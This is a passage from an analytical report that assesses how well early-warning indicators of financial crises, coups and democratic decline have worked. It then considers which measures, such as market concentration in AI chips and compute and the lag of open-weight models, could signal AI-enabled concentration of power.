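Wen, Pica Ciamarra and Cheong (2018), in *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, suspected that many negative results came from measuring too rarely. They sampled exchange rates every 15 or 30 seconds, using about 38 million trades of Australian dollars or Swiss francs for Japanese yen between 1995 and 2010. They counted an alarm when an indicator rose significantly and ended at an unusually high value. They then compared how often one of the largest 5% of exchange-rate movements came within about a day of an alarm with how often one came without an alarm.

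Large movements were more likely after alarms in every case, by a factor of between 1.7 and 11.9. The factor was lowest for autocorrelation in the Swiss franc's exchange rate. Large movements came in at most 5% of cases without an alarm, so they came in fewer than 9% of cases with one, and more than nine in ten of these alarms were false. The factor was highest for variance in the Australian dollar's rate. This may partly reflect the tendency of turbulent days to cluster, which would make high variance a sign of more turbulence even without a tipping point.

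Wen and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the best results on the data they used to test the indicators, so the indicators would probably do worse on new data. When they sampled less often than about every two minutes, most of the alarms became unreliable. The largest crash in the data took only 10 to 15 minutes, after up to three days of warning signals. But infrequent sampling can't fully explain the negative results, because Guttal and colleagues found no slowing even in minute-by-minute share prices.

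### The signals approach

Economists were building warning systems for currency crises before anyone looked for slowing down in markets. The best-known method is the signals approach of Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. They monitored indicators of trade, banking, government finances and the wider economy that tend to behave unusually before a currency collapses. An indicator that crosses its threshold counts as a signal that a crisis may come within the next 24 months.

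They set each threshold by minimising the noise-to-signal ratio, the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. An indicator no better than chance has a ratio of 1. For the invented index of democratic breakdown, thresholds of 80, 60 and 40 would give ratios of 0.13, 0.29 and 0.56. This rule would set the threshold at 80, which gives the fewest false alarms for each hit but misses 12 of the 20 breakdowns. The rule may be acceptable for currency crises, because countries recover from them, but it would be a poor one for an event that nobody can reverse.

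Edison extended the method in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997 and 1998 fairly well. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, Edison's later work confirmed that the method could identify vulnerable countries but gave many false alarms and couldn't predict exactly when a crisis would occur.

The International Monetary Fund began following several models as events unfolded in 1999, which provided a rarer kind of evidence. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one of the two long-horizon models did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on the other was unclear. Two short-horizon private-sector models generally performed poorly.

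### Credit booms

Central banks probably use the credit-to-GDP gap more than any other indicator of banking crises. The gap is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-run trend, which analysts calculate using only data available at the time. If debt is 150% of GDP and the trend is 140%, the gap is 10 percentage points. The Basel III banking rules suggest that regulators start requiring extra capital from banks when the gap passes 2 points, and require the full additional amount at 10.

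When debt builds up slowly and steadily, its trend rises with it, so the gap between them may stay small. Measuring how far a government's reliance on AI exceeds its own trend would have the same weakness, and could miss a dependence that grew over decades.

*Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) combines data on debt and asset prices to predict crises. It draws on the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, who thought crises grow out of booms. In their account, lenders become too optimistic, easy loans push up the prices of shares and houses, and the higher prices seem to justify more loans. When the optimism fades, prices fall but borrowers still owe the debts.

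Greenwood and colleagues used data on 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. They put a country in the "red zone" for business if business debt and share prices had both grown rapidly over the previous three years. The increase in business debt relative to GDP had to be in the top fifth of all country-years in the data, which meant at least about 9 percentage points. The rise in share prices had to be in the top third, or at least roughly 30% after inflation. They defined a household red zone in the same way, using household debt and house prices.

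Banking crises were most common after business debt and share prices had both risen fast. A crisis began within three years in 45% of those cases, compared with 19% when debt had grown fast but share prices had done badly, and 11% when share prices had soared but debt growth was average. In normal times, with neither elevated, the figure was about 7%.

The table shows how well the zones predicted crises. A looser "yellow zone" required only that debt growth be in the top two-fifths and price growth in the top two-thirds. The lead time is the number of years from when a country first entered the zone to the crisis that followed.

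| Alarm | Alarms that a crisis followed within three years | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Average lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red zone, business | 45% | 40% | 11% | 2.9 years |
| Red zone, households | 37% | 48% | 16% | 3.7 years |
| Red zone, either | 36% | 64% | 21% | 3.6 years |
| Red zone, both | 79% | 16% | 3% | 3.0 years |
| Yellow zone, either | 20% | 82% | 59% | 6.3 years |

An official who waited for both red zones before acting would usually have been right, but would have missed five out of six crises. Acting on either yellow zone would have caught most crises, but the official would have been on alert for most of the years between them.

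The thresholds come from the whole period, so someone in 1985 could not have known them. When Greenwood and colleagues recalculated them for each year using only earlier data, the red zones still predicted crises, though slightly less well. The increase in the probability of a crisis fell from 38 to 34 percentage points in the business sector and from 30 to 24 in the household sector. The results also held when they excluded data after 2000, so they don't depend on the 2008 crisis. But the researchers designed the indicator after that crisis, and their data end before any government could have used it to guide policy. Such use might change how well the indicator works.

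The 50 crises in the business data also amount to fewer than 50 independent tests, because many countries boomed and crashed together. The evidence looks much stronger if this overlap is ignored. For crises within four years of a business red zone, the t-statistic (the estimated effect divided by its standard error) falls from 5.6 to 3.1 after correcting for overlap between countries and years.

### Who suffered in 2008

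Predicting which countries a crisis will hurt most should be easier than predicting the crisis itself. Rose and Spiegel (2009), in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, tried to do this in hindsight for 107 countries. They used changes in each country's output, share prices, credit rating and exchange rate during 2008 to estimate how badly it had suffered. They then looked for an explanation among more than sixty possible causes, all measured in 2006 or earlier, including bank regulation, credit growth, house prices, trade imbalances and foreign reserves.

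Of the indicators tested, only the rise in share prices before the crisis reliably predicted how severe it would be. The quality of regulation and the rise in house prices did not. The 2011 update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis*, tried other measures of severity and other groups of countries, and again found few clear indicators. Richer countries seemed to suffer more, and countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected from the slowdown.

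This is consistent with the record of the red zones, because factors that make a banking crisis more likely over sixty years need not explain which countries suffer most in a single worldwide crisis. Rose and Spiegel suggest that the crisis may have begun in the United States and spread to countries regardless of their own weaknesses. Germany, for example, was nowhere near a red zone in 2007, but about a third of the countries in the data were in one. When Greenwood and colleagues took those countries into account, they put the chance of a German crisis within three years at 37%, and Germany had one in 2008.

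Indicators of power concentration could fail in the same way if analysts compiled them one country at a time. A country with independent courts and an army of human soldiers might score well every year and still lose its freedom of action to a foreign government or company with far more advanced AI.

### High risk without a date

On this evidence, measures of accumulated vulnerability have worked better than measures of fluctuation. The comparison is rough, because the studies of slowing down covered falls in share prices and exchange rates, while the studies of vulnerability covered currency collapses and failing banks. None of these studies tested both kinds of indicator on the same crises.

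Even the better indicators leave the timing of a crisis uncertain. After a year in the business red zone, the chance of a crisis was 13% within one year, 27% within two, 45% within three and 48% within four. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006 and its crisis came in 2007, so a warning given in 2002 would have seemed wrong for five years.

This kind of alarm therefore suits precautions that a government can sustain, such as higher capital requirements for banks. For AI-enabled power concentration, the closest equivalent to debt might be the share of military and government work that no longer needs human cooperation.

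Greenwood and colleagues could work out how much debt was dangerous because they had more than 1,200 country-years of data and could count how many crises followed each combination of debt and prices. An analyst could rank governments by how little they depend on human soldiers and officials, but there are no past cases to show where in that ranking the danger begins.

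## How well coups, state failure and democratic decline have been forecast

Coups, civil wars and democratic breakdowns resemble an AI-enabled seizure of power more than banking crises do, and political scientists have tried to forecast them since the 1990s. Their models are fairly good at identifying the countries at risk, but poor at predicting which of those countries will have a coup or a breakdown in a given year. Most of the events used to build the models happened in poor countries with weak institutions, while the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

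### Four variables and two years' notice

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded research group. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. They studied 141 episodes of instability that began between 1955 and 2003. An episode could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a mass killing by the state, or an "adverse regime change". Such a regime change usually meant a fall of six or more points within three years on Polity, a 21-point scale from autocracy to democracy. Episodes began in only 1.9% of country-years.

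Because onsets were so rare, the researchers used a case-control design, as in studies of rare diseases. They matched each of 117 onsets with three randomly chosen countries in the same region that were stable at the time, and compared data on all four countries from two years before the onset. For example, if instability began in an African country in 1969, they picked three African countries that had no instability from at least 1965 to 1971 and compared all four using data from 1967.

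They tried a long list of possible causes and kept four variables:

- the type of regime, in five categories from full autocracy to full democracy;
- infant mortality, compared with the world average;
- whether four or more neighbouring countries had major armed conflicts;
- whether the state severely discriminated against a minority.

Regime type mattered most. The most dangerous was a partial democracy with factionalism, in which elections are competitive but rival blocs treat politics as winner-take-all. Its odds of instability were 37 times those of a full autocracy, other things being equal. The estimate for adverse regime changes alone was 157 times, but there were only 49 such onsets, so the uncertainty range ran from 21 to 1,164. Adding measures of inequality, ethnic diversity and oil exports did not usefully improve the simple model, and neural networks did not predict substantially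 better than it did.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders judge whether a country is factional partly by its political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues responded by adding separate measures of violence and protest, and the effect of regime type hardly changed.

With the threshold set so that missed onsets and false alarms occurred at equal rates, the model correctly classified about 82% of both onsets and stable cases. It did better on adverse regime changes, classifying about 88% correctly. Overall accuracy fell to 75% when the model used data from four years before the onset instead of two.

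A harder test covered the whole world from 1995 to 2004. For each year, the researchers re-estimated the model from earlier data and ranked every eligible country by its risk two years ahead, counting the top fifth as alarms. Of the 21 onsets, 18 came in countries with an alarm, a hit rate of 86%. Another 233 alarms were for country-years without an onset, a false alarm rate of 19%. Only 18 of the 251 alarms (7%) were therefore followed by an onset in the year they referred to.

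In the matched samples, 87% of the country-years in the top tenth of estimated risk came before an onset, compared with about 11% in the worldwide test. The main reason for the difference is that the matched samples were built so that one in four cases was an onset, while the worldwide rate was about one in 59.

Some of the 233 false alarms may have been for countries that had an onset later. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the top tenth would have an onset within five years, and nearly 70% within ten.

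### A peak in the test period

The worldwide test was also less strict than it looks. The researchers estimated the weights from earlier data only, but they chose the variables and the five regime categories after examining the whole period up to 2003, which someone working in 1994 could not have done.

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) later tested the model on different periods. Its predictive power peaked in 1995–2004, the years Goldstone and colleagues had used for their test, and was relatively poor afterwards. The Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies, explained only part of the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and armed conflict, including one that Chenoweth had helped to build, had similar problems.

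Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over time. The original variables may also have suited the test period by luck. Either explanation is a problem for a warning system, because a model can lose much of its accuracy within about a decade, even without a new technology that replaces soldiers and officials.

### Good rankings, poor predictions

Coups are even rarer. Andreas Beger and Michael Ward trained a model on past coups and tested it on the years 2010 to 2019. The area under the ROC curve was 0.81, according to Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?*

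That score is less impressive than it sounds, because only 18 of the roughly 1,500 country-years in the test had a coup attempt. It means that, on average, about 280 country-years without an attempt, or 19% of them, were ranked as riskier than each one with an attempt.

The precision-recall curve shows this problem better. Precision is the share of alarms followed by an event, and recall is the hit rate. The curve plots one against the other at every threshold. The area under it is still 1 for a perfect forecast, but for a random one it is the base rate instead of 0.5.

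V-Dem has published the same two scores for its own model, *V-Forecast*, which estimates the risk of an "adverse regime transition", meaning that a country drops at least one category within two years. The categories, from least to most democratic, are closed autocracy, electoral autocracy, electoral democracy and liberal democracy. *V-Forecast* averages three machine-learning models that use more than 400 variables.

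| Event | Base rate | Area under the ROC curve | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any coup attempt | 1.2% | 0.81 | 0.047 |
| Successful coup | 0.7% | 0.78 | 0.043 |
| Failed coup attempt | 0.6% | 0.80 | 0.021 |
| Adverse regime transition | about 4% | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The two models rank countries about equally well, but V-Dem's score for predicting the events themselves is about eleven times that of a random forecast, while the coup model's score for any coup attempt is only about four times. Coups depend on secret plans, whereas a decline in democracy is usually public and may already be under way when the forecast begins. A country just above the line between two categories also needs only a slight decline to make a transition, and a model can use its distance from that line as a predictor.

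Published coup forecasts reflect how hard it is to predict when coups will happen. Good Authority's *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017* gave Burundi the highest risk of an attempt, at 12%. According to the article, any attempts that year had a good chance of occurring in the 30 highest-ranked countries. The list could help an embassy decide where to keep more staff, but a forecaster who predicted a coup in any one of those countries would probably have been wrong.

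Ward and Beger have also made forecasts in real time, which rules out hindsight. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (2017) describes the six-month forecasts they had produced for the Task Force since 2014, which cover coups, rebellions and protests that remove a national leader. For the first half of 2015, the highest risk they gave any country was 5.8%, for Burkina Faso, followed by Egypt and Ukraine. Yemen was not among the top five, but Houthi rebels drove out its president during those months. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) examines the miss. It does not prove the forecast wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Burkina Faso had a short-lived coup in September 2015, after the six months were over.

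An IMF model seems to have done better on the recent coups in Africa's Sahel region and elsewhere. *Political Fragility* (Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model gave a high probability to most of the coups of 2020 to 2023, which were not in the data used to build it. But a model could achieve a high hit rate by rating most fragile states as dangerous.

Wars pose a similar problem. VIEWS, a system that researchers in Uppsala and Oslo run, forecasts deaths from armed conflict month by month up to three years ahead. Simply expecting this month's wars to continue next month is a strong baseline for such forecasts, because most wars do. New conflicts are much harder to predict. Ward (2013), in *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction*, shows what happened to one model of conflict onsets as the alarm threshold fell:

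| Alarm when the estimated risk exceeds | Onsets caught, out of 33 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 |
| 30% | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 15 | 256 |
| 5% | 21 | 508 |

Even the lowest threshold missed 12 onsets, and at that level about 96% of the alarms were false.

### The risk in rich democracies

The political scientist Daniel Treisman has used historical data to study how likely democracy is to fail. In *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), he accepts that there has been some backsliding but finds that the worldwide proportion of democracies is still close to its peak. The draft version, *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), puts the risk of breakdown in the United States far below that in any democracy that has failed.

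Good Authority, a political science website, gives estimates of the yearly risk of democratic breakdown from a model based on a country's income, growth, political history and neighbours. The estimated risk in the United States reached almost 1 in 25 in the 19th century and had fallen below 1 in 3,000 by 2016. Germany's risk in 1932 was 78 times the 2016 US figure, and Chile's in 1972 was 203 times that figure.

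These multiples imply that the model's estimated risk was less than 3% for Germany in the year before Hitler took power and less than 7% for Chile in the year before Pinochet's coup. Even one of the most endangered democracies in history could therefore look very likely to survive the year.

The American figure of 1 in 3,000 a year is also far lower than the record of rich democracies alone could establish. Thirty rich democracies that each lasted 70 years without a breakdown would provide 2,100 country-years of data. Even if the true risk were 1 in 700 a year, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no breakdowns in that many country-years. To reach 1 in 3,000, a model has to assume that patterns from poorer and younger democracies continue to hold in richer and older ones.

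In 2025 the United States had the fastest decline V-Dem has recorded in an established democracy. V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index combines the quality of elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and judicial and legislative checks on the executive. *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* reports that the American score fell by 24% in a year and the country's rank from 20th to 51st of 179.

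*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) no longer classes the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. The legislature's power to constrain the president declined more than any other component, losing a third of its value and reaching its lowest level in more than a century. The electoral components remained stable.

V-Dem defines losing that status as an adverse regime transition. It isn't a breakdown of democracy, so it doesn't refute the estimate of 1 in 3,000, but it shows how much a model of complete breakdown can leave out. America's income, political history and neighbours barely changed between 2024 and 2025, so a model that relied on them would have produced almost the same estimate in both years.

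### Whether the experts have become gloomier

V-Dem gets most of these scores by asking thousands of experts to rate each country's institutions. Andrew Little and Anne Meng have argued that recent declines may partly reflect growing pessimism among the experts rather than changes in the countries. They looked at more objective evidence, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline. Treisman (2024), in *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, agrees that rulers have not become better at entrenching themselves, and argues that almost all of the deterioration is what one would expect in countries that democratized recently and have lower incomes.

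V-Dem's statistical model adjusts for experts who rate more strictly than others, but it does this by comparing experts with one another, so it can't detect a change in mood that they all share. In V-Dem's defence, Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues argued that relying on specialists in each country may reduce the bias from such shared changes.

*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events* directly tests whether experts are too pessimistic. Little worked with Bright Line Watch, a group that surveys political scientists about American democracy, to examine predictions of 69 events that would be bad for democracy in the United States, with an average of 254 experts per event. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, but 22% happened. In October 2024 the gap was wider, at 44% against 11%.

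The results support both sides. Experts who rated American democracy lowest were also the most pessimistic, as Little and Meng's argument would suggest. Specialists in American politics were the least pessimistic and the most accurate, which supports Knutsen and colleagues, although even they overestimated the risk by almost 20 percentage points. The survey can't show whether experts have become more pessimistic over time, because its questions changed between waves.

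It does give some idea of how much pessimism might matter. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average expert rated American democracy at 65, compared with 70 among experts whose predictions were neither too pessimistic nor too optimistic. If a bias of that size had appeared suddenly in 2025, it would have lowered the score by about 7%, much less than the 24% drop that V-Dem reported. The comparison is rough because the two surveys used different questions and experts may have felt more strongly in 2025.

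Other evaluations also found a decline. *State of U.S. democracy reaches new low, report finds* (Schmitz, 2026) describes an assessment by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation, that puts American democracy at its lowest level in 50 years of measurement. *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026) brings together several such evaluations. These evaluations are not fully independent of one another, because many rely on expert opinion and International IDEA uses some of V-Dem's data.

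Part of the disagreement about the global trend in democracy is over whether to count countries, people or economic output. According to Nord and colleagues, the average country's Liberal Democracy score has fallen 10% from its peak in 2012. The fall is 30% from a 2003 peak when countries are weighted by population, and more than 36% from a 2000 peak when they are weighted by the size of their economies. Democracy could therefore remain stable in most countries while declining where most people and money are. The weighted figures are more relevant to the study of power concentration, since a small country's recovery would do little to restrain a dictator in a large one.

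Objective measures also miss some problems. Counting defeated governments would make Poland's 2023 change of government a success, even though the Constitutional Tribunal remained captured. Elections are also years apart, so this kind of evidence arrives slowly.

Hindsight may distort the experts' scores too. V-Dem recruits more experts and recalculates all its past scores every year. An expert who knows that a government later took over the courts might judge its first steps more harshly than anyone did at the time. A forecasting model tested on these revised scores, as V-Dem's was, could seem more accurate than it would have been in use.

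Combining expert forecasts and correcting them for pessimism can make them much more accurate. Forecast error is often measured as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Always answering 50% gives an error of 0.25. Little found that individual experts did only slightly better, at 0.20. Taking the median expert's prediction for each event and then correcting it for past pessimism cut the error to 0.10. The correction was fitted to the same 69 events used to measure the error, so it would probably work less well on new ones.

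In forecasts for President Trump's second term, the same method lowered from 70% to 41% the estimated chance that he would create a board with the power to review generals and recommend their removal. Forecasts of specific events like this may be more useful for early warning than a general score, because anyone can check whether the event happened.

### Countries as diffusing particles

Physicists have tried to describe political change with the equations they use for particles spreading through a liquid. Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, took 25 of V-Dem's variables for 172 countries from 1900 to 2021. For each country-year, they found similar cases and measured how far those countries had moved over the next few years. The average squared distance after t years roughly followed

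MSD(t) ≈ K·t^α

K reflects the size of a typical movement, and α describes how movements add up over time. If α is 1, the squared distance after three years is three times that after one year, as in ordinary diffusion. If α is 0.5, it is only 1.7 times as large, so something is limiting the country's movement.

Full democracies had a low K and an α below 1, so they changed little and gradually. Autocracies that hold controlled elections also had an α below 1 but a high K, and they tended to stay the same for long periods and then change dramatically. A narrow, very unstable group between the two had an α above 1.

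The ball-in-a-valley model would also produce a low α. In the notation used for critical slowing down, the average squared distance in that model is 2V(1 − e^(−kt)). Fitting the power law to the first three years gives an α of about 0.62 if the recovery rate k is 0.5 a year, and about 0.91 if k is 0.1. α would therefore rise towards 1 in a country whose recovery was slowing.

Poland moved in this direction between 2015 and 2019, while Law and Justice was taking over the courts. But the estimate for Poland comes from pooling similar countries, so it doesn't show that Poland's own recovery had slowed. A country drifting with no valley would also have an α of 1. Pirker-Díaz and colleagues describe past movements but don't test whether α could have predicted them. They also treat countries as independent of one another, which they acknowledge is a large simplification.

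Their choice of variables is a more serious limitation for studying concentrated power. All 25 concern elections, voting rights, parties, civil society, the media and free expression. None measures whether a legislature or a court can restrain the executive, so the method would have missed the part of American democracy that declined most in 2025.

A single score can conceal changes. *The principal components of electoral regimes* (Wiesner, Bien and Wilson, 2024) found that Zimbabwe's Electoral Democracy score barely changed between 2011 and 2021, even though the quality of its elections rose considerably. The paper suggests that better-run elections can make an autocracy more stable when people still lack civil liberties. An analyst looking at the steady score, or even at the improving elections, might miss a government becoming harder to remove.

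### In the countries that build AI

The Task Force model can give little early warning about the United States. One of its indicators is having at least four neighbouring states with armed conflicts, and the United States has only two land neighbours. Its infant mortality is low by world standards and changes slowly. The regime category is the main input that could change quickly. Moving from a full democracy to a partial democracy with factionalism would multiply the estimated odds of instability by about 14, but Polity's coders would reclassify the country only after its politics had visibly deteriorated.

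Polity has long given China a score of −7 on a scale that ends at −10, so the score can't fall by the six points that would qualify as an adverse regime change in the model. If AI allowed one leader to rule without the rest of the Communist Party, power would become far more concentrated, but this would not qualify unless the state collapsed or a radical new regime took over.

If a company became more powerful than its government, these forecasts and datasets might not detect it. Elections could continue, the military would not need to act, and the country's category in V-Dem's four-way classification could stay the same. Forecasters designed their models to predict other events, so a low forecast risk doesn't mean that this kind of power concentration is unlikely.

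The historical cases are also a poor guide to rich countries. Of the Task Force's 141 episodes, 49 were in sub-Saharan Africa. One of the few in a rich democracy was in France in 1958, when an army revolt in Algeria brought down the Fourth Republic. The revolt worked because the government couldn't rely on its soldiers to stop it, and a government with an automated army wouldn't need to rely on soldiers.

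V-Dem's 400 variables cover political institutions, income, population, ethnic groups, coups and wars, but not how much government work AI systems do or who controls those systems.

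## Measuring who controls advanced AI

Figures on who makes, owns and uses advanced AI partly fill the gap left by the political datasets. They are relevant to the first part of extreme power concentration, in which AI enables an actor to acquire power. Most of them measure resources such as chips, computing capacity and revenue, which are only one part of power.

### Nvidia's 6,889 points

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squared percentage shares of all the firms in a market:

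HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated, down from a threshold of 2,500 in the 2010 version.

Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales in the first quarter of 2026 at 83%, which by itself adds 83² = 6,889 points to the index, almost four times the 1,800 mark. How the other 17% is divided makes little difference. The index would be 7,178 if a single rival made all those sales, and close to 6,889 if hundreds of tiny firms shared them.

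Squaring also magnifies small disagreements about the leader's share. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts the top firm's share of AI accelerators (the chips that train and run models) at 86%, which would contribute 7,396 points. An analyst who switched to this estimate from the other source would record a rise of 507 points even if the market had not changed.

*AI Chip Sales*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives quarterly estimates of chip sales for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, based on company revenue, prices and press reports. It converts every chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its peak speed with that of the H100, an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. In most of the uncertainty ranges, the high end is about twice the low end.

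Differences in pricing also distort shares by value. Epoch values Google's own chips at what Google pays its suppliers, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. A share calculated from these prices would overstate how much of the world's computing power comes from Nvidia chips.

### Which layer to measure

Making and running an AI model takes a long chain of inputs, and Akimitsu calculates the index for many of them. The table gives the results as of July 2026, except the figure for developers, which covers 2025.

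| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models released, by developer | not given | about 490 | 20 |
| Use of leading models, by company | 19% | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three together) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
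| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production, by country | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |

AI looks like a competitive industry at the level of models and a monopoly at the level of the machines that print circuits. Public debate and competition authorities concentrate on the models, where the index is lowest. Merger law can do little about concentration at the other end of the supply chain, because the dominant firm or state is often abroad.

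Dominance of an obscure input can matter a great deal even if the input is cheap. Suppose gallium accounted for a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Doubling its price would raise that cost by only 0.1%, but a manufacturer who could get no gallium could make no chips. The high index for gallium did correspond to a power that China used. China required licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned exports to the United States in 2024.

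The choice between counting companies and counting countries affects the index as much as the choice of layer. The usage figures come from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. Counting by company gives an index of 1,149. But Chinese models received about 66% of the activity and American ones about 33%, so counting by country gives 66² + 33², or about 5,400.

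These figures cover one platform at one point in time, and leave out everyone who uses a company's own app. They may also exaggerate the developers' power, because much of the Chinese share went to open-weight models, which anyone can download. A user who runs such a model on their own hardware can keep using it even if the developer objects.

Akimitsu also reports that concentration by country among developers of leading models rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only 23 models, released by July. The same method gives about 4,000 for 2025, the last full year, when Chinese organisations released 79 of 164 such models and American ones 68. The rise since 2023 looks real, but much of it comes from the small 2026 sample.

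### Owners and users of computing capacity

Control of chips passes to whoever buys them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes about a quarter of all the capacity sold since 2022 to Google, the largest owner. If the other four had equal shares, the five companies would contribute about 1,150 points to the index, a sixth of what Nvidia contributes as a seller.

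This is hard to reconcile with Stead and Hobbs's figure of more than two-thirds for Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, which would leave Meta and Oracle with less than 5% between them. Epoch estimates that Meta and Oracle accounted for about a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, so the other three's share is probably well below two-thirds.

Nvidia doesn't publish its sales by customer, so Epoch AI has to estimate them. Nvidia says that roughly half of its data-centre revenue comes from the largest cloud companies. Epoch divides this revenue among them using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on equipment. It puts chips it can't assign into a category called "Other" and does not explicitly model chips smuggled into China. The method is reasonable for tracking an industry, but it would be least reliable for tracking an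 actor building up capacity in secret.

The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing capacity, so they would barely appear in a list of owners. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
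| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% |

Even with the other four estimates held fixed, OpenAI's share could be anywhere from 22% to 33%. A developer could therefore gain five percentage points on its rivals in a year, and no one could tell from these data. The estimates also appeared nine months after the date they describe. OpenAI's capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that pace it nearly triples in nine months.

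These five companies don't use most of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, but their share could become much larger within a few years. That would make it harder for a university, a small country or a new company to rent enough chips to compete, even if the five remained evenly matched.

### Revenue

A developer's revenue shows how much customers will pay for its models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion in August 2026. Annualised figures scale up a short recent period to a full year, so they can mislead when sales are changing fast. Publicly traded companies publish revenue every quarter, while private ones choose when to disclose it.

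Anthropic's revenue was about a tenth of Walmart's, or less than 0.1% of world income by the rough comparison used earlier. It would have to grow more than tenfold to noticeably change any economy-wide measure of concentration.

A developer's sales revenue could also fall while it gained power, if it stopped selling its best model and used it to speed up its own research, trade on financial markets or influence politicians. Sales could equally fall because cheap open models had taken its customers, which would spread power more widely.

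### How far open models lag behind

The lag of open-weight models is the time since a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. It gives some idea of how long a leading company can keep a capability to itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

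Anyone with access to the scores can update this indicator daily, but some of its movement reflects only the time since the last open release. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The lag then grew by a day every day, and it will drop when someone releases a better open model. Comparing lags on release days avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025 and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. These lags show no clear trend.

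The choice of test makes a larger difference. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in the first part of 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in hacking and related skills. A British government institute put the lag in those skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Cyber skills would be more useful for seizing power than most of what a general index covers, so the general figure may be too reassuring.

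*How far behind are open models?* compared 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One possible reason is that some developers train their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

A constant lag can also conceal a growing gap in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from an organisation that campaigns for open source, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every D months among closed models, and open models are L months behind, then closed models can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

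2^(L/D)

Mozilla estimates that the best open models lag the best closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the length of task AI can do doubles every 5.5 months. At those rates, the best closed model can do tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can, so when the closed model can do a 12-hour task, the open model can do one of about seven hours. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would rise to about 3, and the open model could do only a four-hour task. An analyst watching for power concentration should therefore track the gap in ability as well as the lag in months.

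### Models that only their makers can use

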